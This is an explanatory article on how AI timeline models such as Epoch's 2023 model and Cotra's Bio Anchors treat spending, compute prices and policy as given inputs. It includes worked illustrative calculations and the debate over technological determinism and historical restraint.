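# Compute, investment and policy as given inputs in AI timeline models

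## How timeline models use spending, chips and policy

An AI timeline model is a quantitative model that outputs a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for some milestone in AI capability. Common milestones include a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and AI whose wide deployment would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Many of these models are compute-centric, a term used in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). In a compute-centric model, the modeller projects how much computation developers will have for training AI systems, estimates how much the milestone requires, and finds the year when the supply passes the requirement.

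A projection of computation depends on assumptions about what companies will spend, what chip makers will sell them and what governments will allow. Many modellers take all three as given. Critics call this technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society adapts to it. How valid this criticism is depends on where each of the three enters the calculation.

### The shared skeleton

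Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training an AI system. It depends on how many dollars the developer spends on the training run and how many operations a dollar buys. Better algorithms then make each operation go further: if a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the operations, the developer is as well off as with three times the hardware. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so

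effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

and the milestone arrives when this product crosses a required level.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published a minimal version of such a model in 2023. In the model, transformative AI becomes achievable once A × I × F > T, where A is algorithmic progress, I is investment in the training run, F is FLOP per dollar and T is the requirement. Because these values are uncertain, the program runs many times, each time drawing growth rates, ceilings and a requirement from probability distributions. The probability of arrival by a given year is the share of runs in which the product has passed T by then. The default settings gave 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050, though Epoch warned against reading the output as its authors' overall view.

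A smaller example, using illustrative numbers rather than forecasts, shows how the parts interact. Suppose effective compute must still grow ten-thousandfold, or four orders of magnitude. If spending grows 2.5x a year, operations per dollar 1.4x and algorithmic efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 10.5x a year, or about 1.02 orders of magnitude. Dividing 4 by 1.02 gives about 3.9 years. The table shows the results for different growth rates.

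| Assumption | Effective compute grows per year | Years to close the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As stated | 10.5x | 3.9 |
| Spending grows 3.5x a year | 14.7x | 3.4 |
| Spending stays flat | 4.2x | 6.4 |
| Spending stays flat and algorithms slow to 2x | 2.8x | 8.9 |

The last row is included because the three factors may not be independent. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and experiments need compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which the user supplies the path of compute, and experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress. If that is right, the 6.4 years for flat spending is too short, because it assumes algorithms keep improving at 3x a year with no growth in the budget for testing them.

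The growth rates are close to published ones. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), multiplies growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which it rounds down to 10x a year. For operations per dollar, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 1.3x a year, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, gives 1.49x since 2023. That growth was uneven, with almost none through mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. For algorithms, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also estimates around 3x a year, by taking the falling price of running open models at a given level of performance and dividing out the part due to cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety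 Report 2026* gives a wider range of 2x to 6x.

The four orders of magnitude required in the example have no comparable support. The requirement is the hardest part of any such model to estimate. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the human brain's computation, a common anchor for the requirement, vary by orders of magnitude. In the example, each extra order of magnitude adds about one year if spending keeps growing and 1.6 years if it doesn't, so a mistake about the requirement matters more when spending has stopped growing.

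### Some terms, on the same example

An *exogenous input* is a quantity set outside the model and unaffected by anything inside it. Spending is exogenous here because it grows 2.5x a year whatever happens to chips or algorithms. The 2.5 is a *parameter*, a number the modeller picks or estimates that determines how a quantity behaves.

An *endogenous variable* is a quantity that the model computes from its other parts. Spending becomes one if the modeller replaces the fixed path with a rule, for instance that every tenfold rise in effective compute brings in enough revenue to raise spending 2.5-fold. With the other rates unchanged, the gap still takes about 3.9 years to close under this rule. If algorithmic progress slows to 2x a year, however, the gap takes 4.7 years to close with the fixed path and 5.4 years with the rule. The rule gives a longer time because slower algorithmic progress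 means less revenue, which reduces spending growth to about 2x a year.

A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of what happens if a stated condition holds, such as 3.9 years if spending keeps growing 2.5x a year. Strictly, every output that depends on an exogenous input is conditional on that input, even if the modeller doesn't state the condition.

An *intervention variable* is an input that represents a decision, such as a legal cap on training compute, and that a user can change to see its effect on the output. If governments freeze training compute at today's level from the start, only better algorithms increase the product, by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, and the gap takes 8.4 years to close. If the freeze comes after two years, about half the gap has already closed by then, and closing all of it takes 6.1 years in total. Both figures assume that the cap holds and that algorithms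 keep improving 3x a year.

### Where policy goes

The simplest treatment leaves policy out. Epoch's 2023 equation has no term for laws, treaties or export rules. For a while, visitors to the model's web page could adjust its growth rates, so someone who expected regulation could enter slower investment growth, but they had to work out the size of the slowdown elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues say in a footnote that legal and regulatory constraints are outside the scope of their report. They then extend the 10x annual growth rate for a hypothetical decade, which multiplies effective compute by ten billion.

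A model can also include policy implicitly, through a growth rate. Any rate estimated from past data reflects the permits, subsidies, taxes and export rules of those years. A modeller who extends the rate into the future assumes that those policies will continue, and that the size of training runs will still have no legal limit. This assumption is harder to notice than an omission because the rate looks purely empirical.

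Forecasters can also fold policy into a timeline by judgement. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023) estimates that transformative AI will probably arrive within 15 years if there is no coordinated delay, substantial regulation, great-power war or global depression. Its unconditional median is about 20 years. The longer estimate allows for regulation, which the paper describes as likely to be substantial, but also for every other delay and the chance that the model is wrong, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't show how long a particular law would delay transformative AI.

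The remaining option is to make policy a setting that the modeller can turn on or off, as with the compute cap. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions of this type, such as how timelines change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. They argue that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. But adding a policy setting requires more assumptions. For the cap, the modeller must state what it does to algorithmic research, how many developers evade it and how long it lasts, and the result can depend more on those guesses than on the cap.

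### Why modellers hold inputs fixed

Modelers take spending, chips and policy as given largely to keep their models tractable. Each quantity that a model calculates for itself needs an equation and more parameters, which may be less well known than the fixed path they replace. Sarma and colleagues make this point about a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI speeds up AI research. The parameters for how fast and how far AI automates research are highly uncertain, and they dominate the model's output. A fixed path is also easy to inspect and dispute.

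Treating these inputs as given may also be accurate enough over a short period. According to Epoch's dashboard, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the compute for a two-year forecast is already under construction or on order. The approximation fails over decades, because training budgets have grown so much faster than the world economy that a straight extrapolation ends with a training run that costs more than the world produces. Epoch's 2023 model therefore limits the share of gross world product that can be spent on one run, with an 80% interval for that limit of 0.0137% to 1.46%. The top of that range is about a hundred times the bottom, and where the true limit falls within it would depend on decisions by companies, investors and governments.

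Modellers also lack data on political decisions. They can fit a curve to a decade of chip prices and training runs, but they have no comparable series of treaties or moratoria on AI training, so any probability they give for one is a judgement based on little more than analogy. Leaving policy out of the model avoids a made-up number, but it also amounts to assigning new restrictions a probability of zero, unless the modeller labels the forecast as conditional on no new restrictions.

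### The inputs in late 2026

According to Epoch's dashboard, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5x a year. These figures are consistent, since multiplying 3.5 by the 1.49x annual growth in chip performance per dollar gives 5.2. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023.

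Capital spending is even larger and grows even more slowly. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the October guidance for 2026 from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta and gets $720–740 billion, with over $210 billion spent in the third quarter. IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, citing the New York Times, puts the year's total at roughly three times the total two years earlier. That is growth of about 1.7x a year, half the growth rate of training costs.

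Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has a capacity of about 950 megawatts and chips equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor.

These series measure different things, and a modeller has to pick one for the spending term. Capital spending is a poor proxy for the cost of a training run because it pays for buildings and servers that also run finished AI systems for customers. The illustrative gap takes 4.7 years to close if spending grows 1.7x a year, and 3.4 years if it grows 3.5x. Developers' own budgets are growing faster than the supply of chips. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at 4x a year and OpenAI's at 3x. Epoch AI thinks this growth could slow once the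 top laboratories take up a much larger share of the world's compute.

### Fixed in the model, open in the world

An input is exogenous if its value is set outside the model, whether or not anyone can change it. In the example, both spending and the requirement are exogenous. Company boards choose spending and can revise it, but the requirement may be a fact about learning and computation that nobody can choose. An endogenous variable does not represent a decision either, since under the reinvestment rule the formula determines what developers spend and no board can refuse.

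The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls exponential growth in compute, algorithms and data "technically feasible" until around 2030. This claim is about what chip factories, power supplies and finance could sustain. It does not cover whether companies will keep paying for the growth or whether governments will keep permitting it.

The spending figures for 2026 have changed during the year. Fitzgerald's tally of guidance for the four companies rose from a little over $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July. By October Meta had raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion and Microsoft had cut its figure by the same amount. Microsoft's cut followed late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers, so it reflects supply limits as well as the company's own choices, and a single growth rate can't separate the two.

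Investors also influence spending. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell almost 13% in a day after the company reported $51.4 billion in quarterly capital spending and disappointing earnings. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that 52% of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a spending cut within six months. The skeleton equation could represent that expectation only as a lower growth rate for spending, without showing who made the decision.

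## The charge of technological determinism, and the replies to it

Sociologists and historians of technology argued about technological determinism long before AI timeline models existed. They mostly use the term to criticize one another, and few apply it to themselves. The term covers several complaints, only some of which apply to timeline models.

### Kinds of determinism

Sally Wyatt's *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008) distinguishes four kinds of determinism. People use justificatory determinism to defend a decision as inevitable, as when an employer tells staff that new machines leave no alternative to redundancies. Descriptive determinism is what scholars identify in other people's thinking, usually to reject it. Researchers who practise methodological determinism start with the technology available to a society and trace its effects. Normative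 determinism concerns technological systems that have grown so large and complex that political institutions no longer control them.

A model with a fixed spending path looks most like what Wyatt calls methodological determinism. The modeller starts from chips and algorithms and leaves politics in the background, but need not believe that boards or legislatures are powerless. If a chief executive then quotes the model's date to explain why the company cannot wait, that is justificatory determinism, even though the model is the same. Wyatt's categories therefore apply to how people use a model at least as much as to the model itself.

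In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe divided the subject differently, treating determinism as a family of claims about how far technology follows its own course and how strongly it shapes society. Timeline models bear mainly on the first question, since they output a date, not a description of the resulting society. Dafoe also argues that determinists and their opponents can both be right, at different scales. A historian following one laboratory for five years sees people making choices, while one comparing civilisations over centuries sees rivals adopting the same useful inventions. A forecast about a handful of companies over the next few years is much closer in scale to the laboratory study.

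The sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, also reject a "hard" determinism in which technology simply causes social change, but not a "soft" one in which it is a strong influence among others. They object to the hard version partly on political grounds, because people who believe it think about how to adapt to technology and stop thinking about how to shape it. Dotson (2015), writing later about Silicon Valley's case for innovation without prior permission, described the antidemocratic slant of determinism as well recognised in his field.

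### How expectations sustain a trend

A growth rate estimated from past data partly reflects what people expected at the time. MacKenzie argued in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that regular technical patterns, such as the rising speed of computers, persist partly because engineers and investors believe they will.

MacKenzie's main case is the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed on how fast speeds would rise, for example tenfold every five years. Designers used such estimates to decide how fast their next machine had to be to compete. The designer of the ETA10 told MacKenzie that he had set out to make it ten times as fast as its predecessor. A microchip expert advised him that better chips would make it about four times as fast, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by running several processors at once. The expectation also discouraged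 designers from aiming higher, because a higher target meant more risk of failure and a higher price, and few supercomputers sold for more than $20 million.

MacKenzie had not yet interviewed Seymour Cray, the best-known designer in the field, or the Japanese designers, so the account of how engineers reasoned relies heavily on one man's recollection. But the mechanism is plausible, and it has an odd consequence for forecasting. In the previous section's illustrative example, the milestone was 3.4 years away if spending grew 3.5x a year and 6.4 years away if spending stayed flat. Suppose investors raise spending 3.5x a year if they expect the milestone within four years, and otherwise keep it flat. A forecaster whom everyone believes could then announce either 3.4 or 6.4 years, and investors would spend at the rate that made the forecast true. The chips and algorithms are the same in both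 cases, so the technology alone doesn't determine which forecast comes true. If the forecaster instead extrapolated spending growth of 2.5x a year and announced 3.9 years, the forecast would be wrong, because investors would respond by raising spending faster than that.

The rule in this example is much too sharp to be realistic. Investors also watch revenue, interest rates and one another, and no single forecast influences them that much. If they responded less strongly to the forecast, the two answers would merge into one, though the forecast would still be one of the causes of the date.

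MacKenzie's discussion of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a microchip, applies even more directly to timeline modelling. He complained that economists and sociologists had written a great deal about the effects of this pattern and almost nothing about its causes. They treated it as a natural trajectory, which a timeline modeller would call an exogenous input.

A trend can sustain itself in this way even when many of the people involved dislike it. Some opponents of ever more accurate nuclear missiles feared that accuracy would make a first strike attractive. According to MacKenzie, they often felt unable to object because they assumed that greater accuracy was coming anyway and that no arms control agreement could stop it, and their silence helped bring it about.

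He qualified this argument. Many confident technological predictions fail, and he thought it foolish to deny that the material world limits which patterns can last. Shared belief would not have doubled the number of components on a chip if the chips hadn't worked.

### The charge against AI forecasts

Critics in 2025 and 2026 applied the charge to AI, though mostly to essays, speeches and published dates rather than to the equations of a timeline model. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* criticizes political rhetoric, including Senator Bernie Sanders's, that presents AI as fundamentally out of control. In that view, people can at most put up "guardrails" against excesses, so regulation only helps them cope with AI, when it could be used to decide what kind of AI to build.

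Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, writes in *Technocalvinism* that advanced AI is approaching quickly because "we are spending lots of money to make this happen", and not because anything has fixed its course. He lists decisions that led to this spending. Google published its research on the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with a billion dollars promised by donors who expected no return. Its release of ChatGPT then set off the investment boom, although most people at the company had not expected the product to succeed. Drago concludes that these choices brought general AI decades closer. As evidence, he notes that expert timelines have shrunk tenfold since 2020, but this shows only that experts changed their minds, which they might have done because the date moved or because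 they had been wrong about it before.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is among the best-known arguments against forecasts of rapid transformation. It rejects technological determinism by name, especially the idea that AI is itself an agent that determines its future. But its main disagreement with the forecasters is about how slowly firms and institutions adopt new technology, not about treating spending or chip supply as fixed. A modeller could accept everything it says about adoption without changing the compute path.

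Sarma and colleagues address the models more directly. Besides asking for conditional forecasts, they say that compute-centric models increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI. If that is right, a published timeline can influence the spending it takes as given, much as the expected speed of supercomputers influenced the next design. They want independent institutions, rather than the organisations whose futures are at issue, to challenge the models' core assumptions, vary the inputs openly and compare predictions with outcomes.

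### Three claims that need different evidence

These criticisms run together three claims about a timeline model, any of which could be true without the others.

The first is that the modeller has made an error by holding fixed an input that responds to events outside the model. Spending might fall after a disappointing product, for instance. Economists can estimate the response from how budgets changed after past surprises, add it to the model and see how far the date moves. In the illustrative example with slower algorithms, tying spending to revenue moved the date from 4.7 years to 5.4. That error is real, but it is smaller than the effect of being wrong by one order of magnitude about how much compute the milestone requires. A critic who shows only that an input responds to something, which is easy, hasn't shown that the response matters.

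Another criticism is that a growth rate of 2.5x a year may be accurate without explaining how boards, lenders and ministries produce it. Moore's Law is a precedent, because it was an excellent predictor for decades while few social scientists asked what kept it going. Better data on spending would not answer this criticism. Readers can check whether it applies to a model by trying to name, from the model and its documentation, who sets each input and what the output would be if they chose differently.

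The remaining claim is that the way timelines are communicated leads readers to treat the date as unavoidable. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* describes this danger for technology in general. People who should help decide how schools, clinics and workplaces use a technology may "abdicate their civic responsibility" because they see no point in fighting the inevitable. Inspecting the model cannot show whether AI timelines have this effect on readers. A researcher could test it by showing one group a bare date and another group the same date with its conditions, then asking both whether a new law could change it.

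### Given does not mean inevitable

Modellers can reply that the charge confuses a method with a belief. An engineer who designs a bridge for a given volume of traffic can still believe that someone could close the road. Similarly, a modeller who enters a spending path is working out what follows from it, without claiming that it must occur. Some modellers state this openly. The AI Futures Project, for example, labels its forecasts as conditional on no slowdown.

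This is logically correct, and it means that an equation doesn't reveal a modeller's politics. It also helps with communication, at least for readers who see the label. But it doesn't correct a modelling error, because a wrong response is wrong whatever the modeller believes, and it doesn't supply a missing explanation. The engineer's reply is also less convincing if the published traffic forecast is one of the reasons people decide to drive.

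### The argument from competition

Other defenders go further and argue that the inputs are close to fixed, because competition leaves the people who set them little choice. Dafoe states the general form of this argument, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. States and firms that decline a useful technology lose wars or markets to those that adopt it, so over time the adopters survive, whatever anyone would have preferred. The argument assumes competition and a real advantage from adoption, so it doesn't depend on technology having a force of its own.

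The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, apply technological determinism to AI most boldly. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already settled the future of civilisation "to a first approximation". All three worked at Epoch AI before starting the company, so in this case people with forecasting experience do hold the determinist view.

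Barnett and colleagues begin by arguing that each technology needs earlier ones, and that once those exist somebody soon takes the next step. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies without contact also develop similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached the Aztecs, they found irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

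Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have restrained nuclear power, but they attribute this to cheap substitutes such as coal and gas. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. Human cloning looks to them like a real exception, but it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. AI could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so in their view a country that refused it would soon fall far behind and could not go without it for long.

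Drago disputes the history. He points out that the peoples of Mesoamerica built wide roads and put wheels on toys but never used wheels for transport. Renewable energy, he adds, became competitive because governments and investors funded it through years when it wasn't. His sharpest objection is that the thesis is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can decide whether a technology offered a decisive advantage after seeing whether it arrived. This weakens the historical evidence, but it has less force against the prediction about AI, where Barnett and colleagues name the advantage in advance. They have a commercial interest in the conclusion, since their essay ends by recruiting engineers, but that isn't a reason to think the argument false.

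For timeline models, the dispute about the wheel matters less than a smaller concession by Barnett and colleagues, who accept that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible" and say only that nobody can prevent the technology altogether. Timeline models output a date, and someone who believes that full automation is certain to arrive eventually can still think that a treaty would delay it by ten years. For that person, a model without a treaty leaves out a large part of the answer. Even the two-year gap between sufficient compute and GPT-4 is about half the illustrative forecast of 3.9 years.

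Competition is also in tension with treating inputs as fixed. If each company spends because its rivals do, a modeller who takes competition seriously has a reason to make spending an endogenous variable. A steady race may look like a steady growth rate, but spending departs from that rate when a leader stops, runs out of money or signs an agreement, because the others then face different incentives. Companies also respond to what they expect their rivals to do. MacKenzie notes that managers who disliked mechanisation often accepted it because they assumed that other firms would mechanise and drive them out of business. Such a manager might decide differently with good evidence that the others were holding back.

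### Why begin with a baseline

Policymakers may also want the forecast that critics dislike, because before deciding whether to act, they need to know what is likely to happen without action, and how soon. Budget offices similarly project spending under current law before they estimate the cost of a proposal. In the illustrative example, freezing training compute moves the milestone from 3.9 years to 8.4, and calculating that 4.5-year delay requires the baseline forecast. Despite their criticism, Sarma and colleagues think that the baseline's inputs, compute trends and capital investment, have real predictive value, because the trends follow from hardware economics and investors have their own money at stake.

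This seems to justify producing a baseline, but is a weaker argument for producing only a baseline. An official who receives only the figure of 3.9 years learns that the matter may be urgent, but not whether a freeze would delay the forecast date by four years or four months. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. A baseline also needs a definition of "no intervention", which can mean no new laws, no enforcement of existing ones, or no voluntary pause by a company. These may give different dates.

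### Technologies that people held back

The more often slowdowns happen, the more a no-slowdown baseline leaves out. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that restraint is fairly common and that people interested in AI risk had dismissed it too quickly. One of her examples is the United States Food and Drug Administration's ban on human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus, which lasted from the 1970s until the 2000s although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Another is the voluntary pause that leading biologists called for in 1974 on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules.

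Grace also questions whether AI is a race that every sensible actor must join. Winning is valuable only if the winner survives, so a government that thinks advanced AI would probably kill its own citizens gains little by building it before a rival does. It also has a strong reason to persuade the rival of the danger. The strength of the competitive pressure therefore depends on what the competitors believe about the risk. Barnett and colleagues expect great benefits from automation, so it isn't surprising that they see overwhelming pressure.

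In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas examines the history of technological restraint for lessons about AI, and considers why people might underestimate how often it occurs. One reason to expect this mistake is selection, since anyone who learns the history of technology from the technologies that exist will find few that people gave up. A technology that was built leaves products, patents and users, while one that a ministry abandoned at the planning stage may leave only a file in an archive.

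Sweden is a useful test because Barnett and colleagues rely most on the example of nuclear weapons. Sweden researched a bomb after the Second World War and had the industry to continue, but gave up the option in the 1960s. A defender of the competition argument can answer that Sweden expected American protection and so had a substitute for the bomb. That may be true, but then an alliance can change the incentives that the argument treats as given.

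A more serious objection is that Sweden's restraint did not delay the first nuclear weapon, which already existed. An AI timeline model usually estimates when the first system anywhere will reach a milestone. If ten developers hold back but an eleventh, equally advanced, does not, the date stays the same. Cases in which most countries declined a technology that a few already had are therefore weak evidence about how far restraint can move that date. The pause in genetic engineering is better evidence because it applied to researchers at the frontier, but it covered only some experiments and ended within about a year. The vaccine ban lasted much longer, but no government expected a military advantage from the product it held back. This is the kind of case Barnett and colleagues would expect to find.

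The historical record seems to rule out a zero probability of restraint, but it offers little basis for choosing a number above zero. Delays have ranged from months to decades. They lasted longest where competitive pressure was weak, but the two sides disagree about how strong that pressure is for AI.

### Questions to put to a model

The claims about error, explanation and communication can be put to any timeline model as questions:

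1. Does the input respond to anything that the model leaves out, and how far would the date move if the modeller included that response?
2. Can a reader tell who sets the input, and what date the model would give if they decided differently?
3. Do the people who hear the date also hear its conditions, and do they understand that a decision could change it?

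## Bio Anchors: a spending schedule fixed in advance

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. The report, known as Bio Anchors, became the most influential AI timeline model of the early 2020s. Cotra wanted to estimate when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, which she defined in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as software that makes economic growth ten times faster.

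### How much compute, and when

Cotra first asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative system with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody had built such a system, so she made six estimates by analogy with biology and called them anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs during childhood. The evolution anchor is the computation performed over the course of evolution from the first animals with neurons to humans. For three neural network anchors, Bio Anchors infers the size of a comparable artificial network from the brain's computing speed and uses experimental results to estimate how many training examples it would need. These three differ in how much computation each example takes. Learning from the outcome of a long project takes far more than predicting the next word of a text. The genome anchor bases the size of the network on the human genome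 instead.

Cotra gave each of the six anchors a weight and combined them into one probability distribution. According to Epoch AI, she reserved 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low. Matthew Barnett (2022) notes in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that the resulting distribution gives real weight to requirements anywhere from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP.

Cotra then separately forecast the price of computation, algorithmic progress, and willingness to spend on a single training run. She expected the price to halve every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the compute requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. Together, the three trends give the compute that a developer can afford in each year, and the probability for that year is the share of the distribution below this amount. Her best guesses gave about 46% by 2050 and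 78% by 2100.

### The spending schedule

Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes the report's reasons for each number in the schedule.

The schedule starts at $1 billion for the most expensive training run in 2025. To reach that from 2020, developers would have to double their spending about every six months, which Cotra thought was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google. She also thought enthusiasm for deep learning would lead several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run before it earned much.

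From 2025 to 2040, spending doubles about every two years and reaches $100 billion. Cotra based that figure on what a company could raise. The largest technology companies each held $50–100 billion or more in cash and were worth close to $1 trillion. She guessed that one of them could borrow 10–50% of its market value for a project this promising, which would add $100–500 billion. A whole project might cost two to ten times as much as the computation for its final run, so she arrived at $100 billion for that computation.

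Bio Anchors caps spending on a single training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which it assumes will grow 3% a year. The cap is based on the Manhattan Project, which cost a total of 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost 3.6% over its four peak years. It is generous by that standard, since one training run could cost a slightly larger share of GDP than Apollo averaged per year at its peak.

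The two-year doubling time is rounded. To grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, spending has to double every 2.3 years. Doubling every two years would bring it to $181 billion. Hadshar lists the doubling time in Cotra's model as 2.5 years, which would bring it to $64 billion.

None of these inputs represents regulation or deliberate delay. Governments appear only in the spending ceiling, as an example of how much a determined state has been willing to spend. A user could represent a treaty only by slowing spending growth or lowering the ceiling, as in Epoch's 2023 model.

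Cotra's reasoning for the schedule also included an expectation that AI companies would grow and borrow more if AI kept improving, but the schedule itself leaves out this feedback. Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of compute, similarly told Fortune (2024) that for anyone to spend 1% of GDP on one run, "the capabilities need to be quite good". The model applies the same spending path whether transformative AI needs 10^30 FLOP or 10^45, even though in the second case investors might see disappointing results for decades despite heavy spending.

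### How far spending moves the date

Suppose the largest run costs $1 billion in 2025. If spending doubles every two years, it reaches $32 billion in 2035. If it doubles every year, it reaches about $1 trillion, though Cotra's ceiling would cap it at roughly $340 billion.

If nothing else improved, faster doubling of spending would make a $32 billion run affordable in 2030, five years sooner. The shift is smaller when chips and algorithms also improve, because spending then doesn't have to grow as much. The table shows this for three compute requirements. It assumes that the price of computing and the amount of compute required both halve every 2.5 years, and that the spending ceiling is $250 billion in 2025 and rises 3% a year.

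| Year affordable if spending doubles every two years | Spending doubles every year | Spending stays at $1 billion | Algorithms improve 3x a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2035 | 2.8 years earlier | 6.3 years later | 4.8 years earlier |
| 2040 | 1.3 years earlier | 9.4 years later | 7.2 years earlier |
| 2050 | No change | 11.3 years later | 13.3 years earlier |

Faster spending does not change the 2050 date because both schedules reach the spending ceiling well before then, in 2033 and 2042. Near Cotra's median, the level of the ceiling matters more than how quickly spending reaches it. Lowering the ceiling tenfold would delay the 2050 date by about four years.

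Slower spending has a larger effect. The column with spending held at $1 billion could represent a legal limit on the cost of a training run, if everyone obeyed it and algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

Hadshar's comparison includes another forecast of slow spending growth. In a 2022 tournament, experienced forecasters with good track records predicted, in effect, that spending on the largest run would double every 8.4 years and computing prices would halve every 4.1 years. At that rate, even a $1 billion run in 2025 would grow only to about $8 billion by 2050. With the forecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of around 2090. Their doubling time for spending contributed more to the difference from Cotra's own median than any of their other inputs.

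### Barnett's objection and Epoch's adjustable model

Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, thought the report useful but objected that Cotra used a single number for each of the three trends: prices, algorithms and spending. The uncertainty in the final forecast therefore came almost entirely from the biological anchors. The range of dates would have been much wider if she had also allowed for uncertainty in the trends.

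He also thought her hardware forecast was too optimistic. Prices had been halving about every 3.5 years, and he saw an 80% chance that the report dated its hardware milestones too early. He argued that correcting both problems would make the forecast later as well as less certain. One reader replied that extra uncertainty should also raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030, since the trends could turn out faster than Cotra assumed, as the trend in algorithms did.

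Barnett's objection concerns uncertainty about the spending rate, not who decides it. Replacing 2.5 years with a range would reflect that uncertainty, but an official still couldn't use the forecast to estimate a law's effect.

Epoch AI adopted such ranges in its 2023 model. It estimated the compute requirement with the Direct Approach, developed by Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu. They start from measurements of how much better language models predict text as compute grows. They then estimate how much compute a model would need before an expert judge had to read a passage as long as a scientific paper to tell its writing from a human scientist's. Developers may find a method that needs less compute than imitating people, so this estimate is an upper bound, and Epoch AI shifted the distribution downwards to account for that.

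Spending in this model starts at $61 million for the largest run of 2023. Epoch first gave annual spending growth an 80% range of 34–91%, then raised this to 146–246% in October 2023. It had come to think that growth across all significant training runs was a sounder basis than growth in only the largest ones. At the midpoints of the two ranges, spending would reach $1.6 billion or $110 billion in 2030, before any ceiling, so the choice of which past runs to count changed the projection almost seventyfold.

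With the revised settings, the median arrival date was 2029, and the 80% range ran from 2025 to 2084. The adjustable growth rates, which Epoch switched off in March 2024, let a user choose how fast investment grew but didn't make it respond to anything. Epoch contrasted its approach with models that calculate investment from economic causes. Barnett later acknowledged that the timelines model leaves out exogenous delays, and counted this as one way the model was aggressive.

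### The record up to 2026

In August 2022, Cotra revised her median from 2050 to 2040, even though she had become less confident about the start of her spending schedule. A market downturn had hit technology companies hard, and a $1 billion training run by 2025 seemed a little less likely.

Part of the revision concerned chips. She had based her prices on renting an ageing processor at public rates. The newer model was two to three times better value, large companies paid a third to a half of the public rates, and developers were using more of each chip's capacity. These corrections raise operations per dollar roughly tenfold. In the example above, a tenfold increase would bring a 2050 date forward by about four years, so other changes must account for more than half of her revision.

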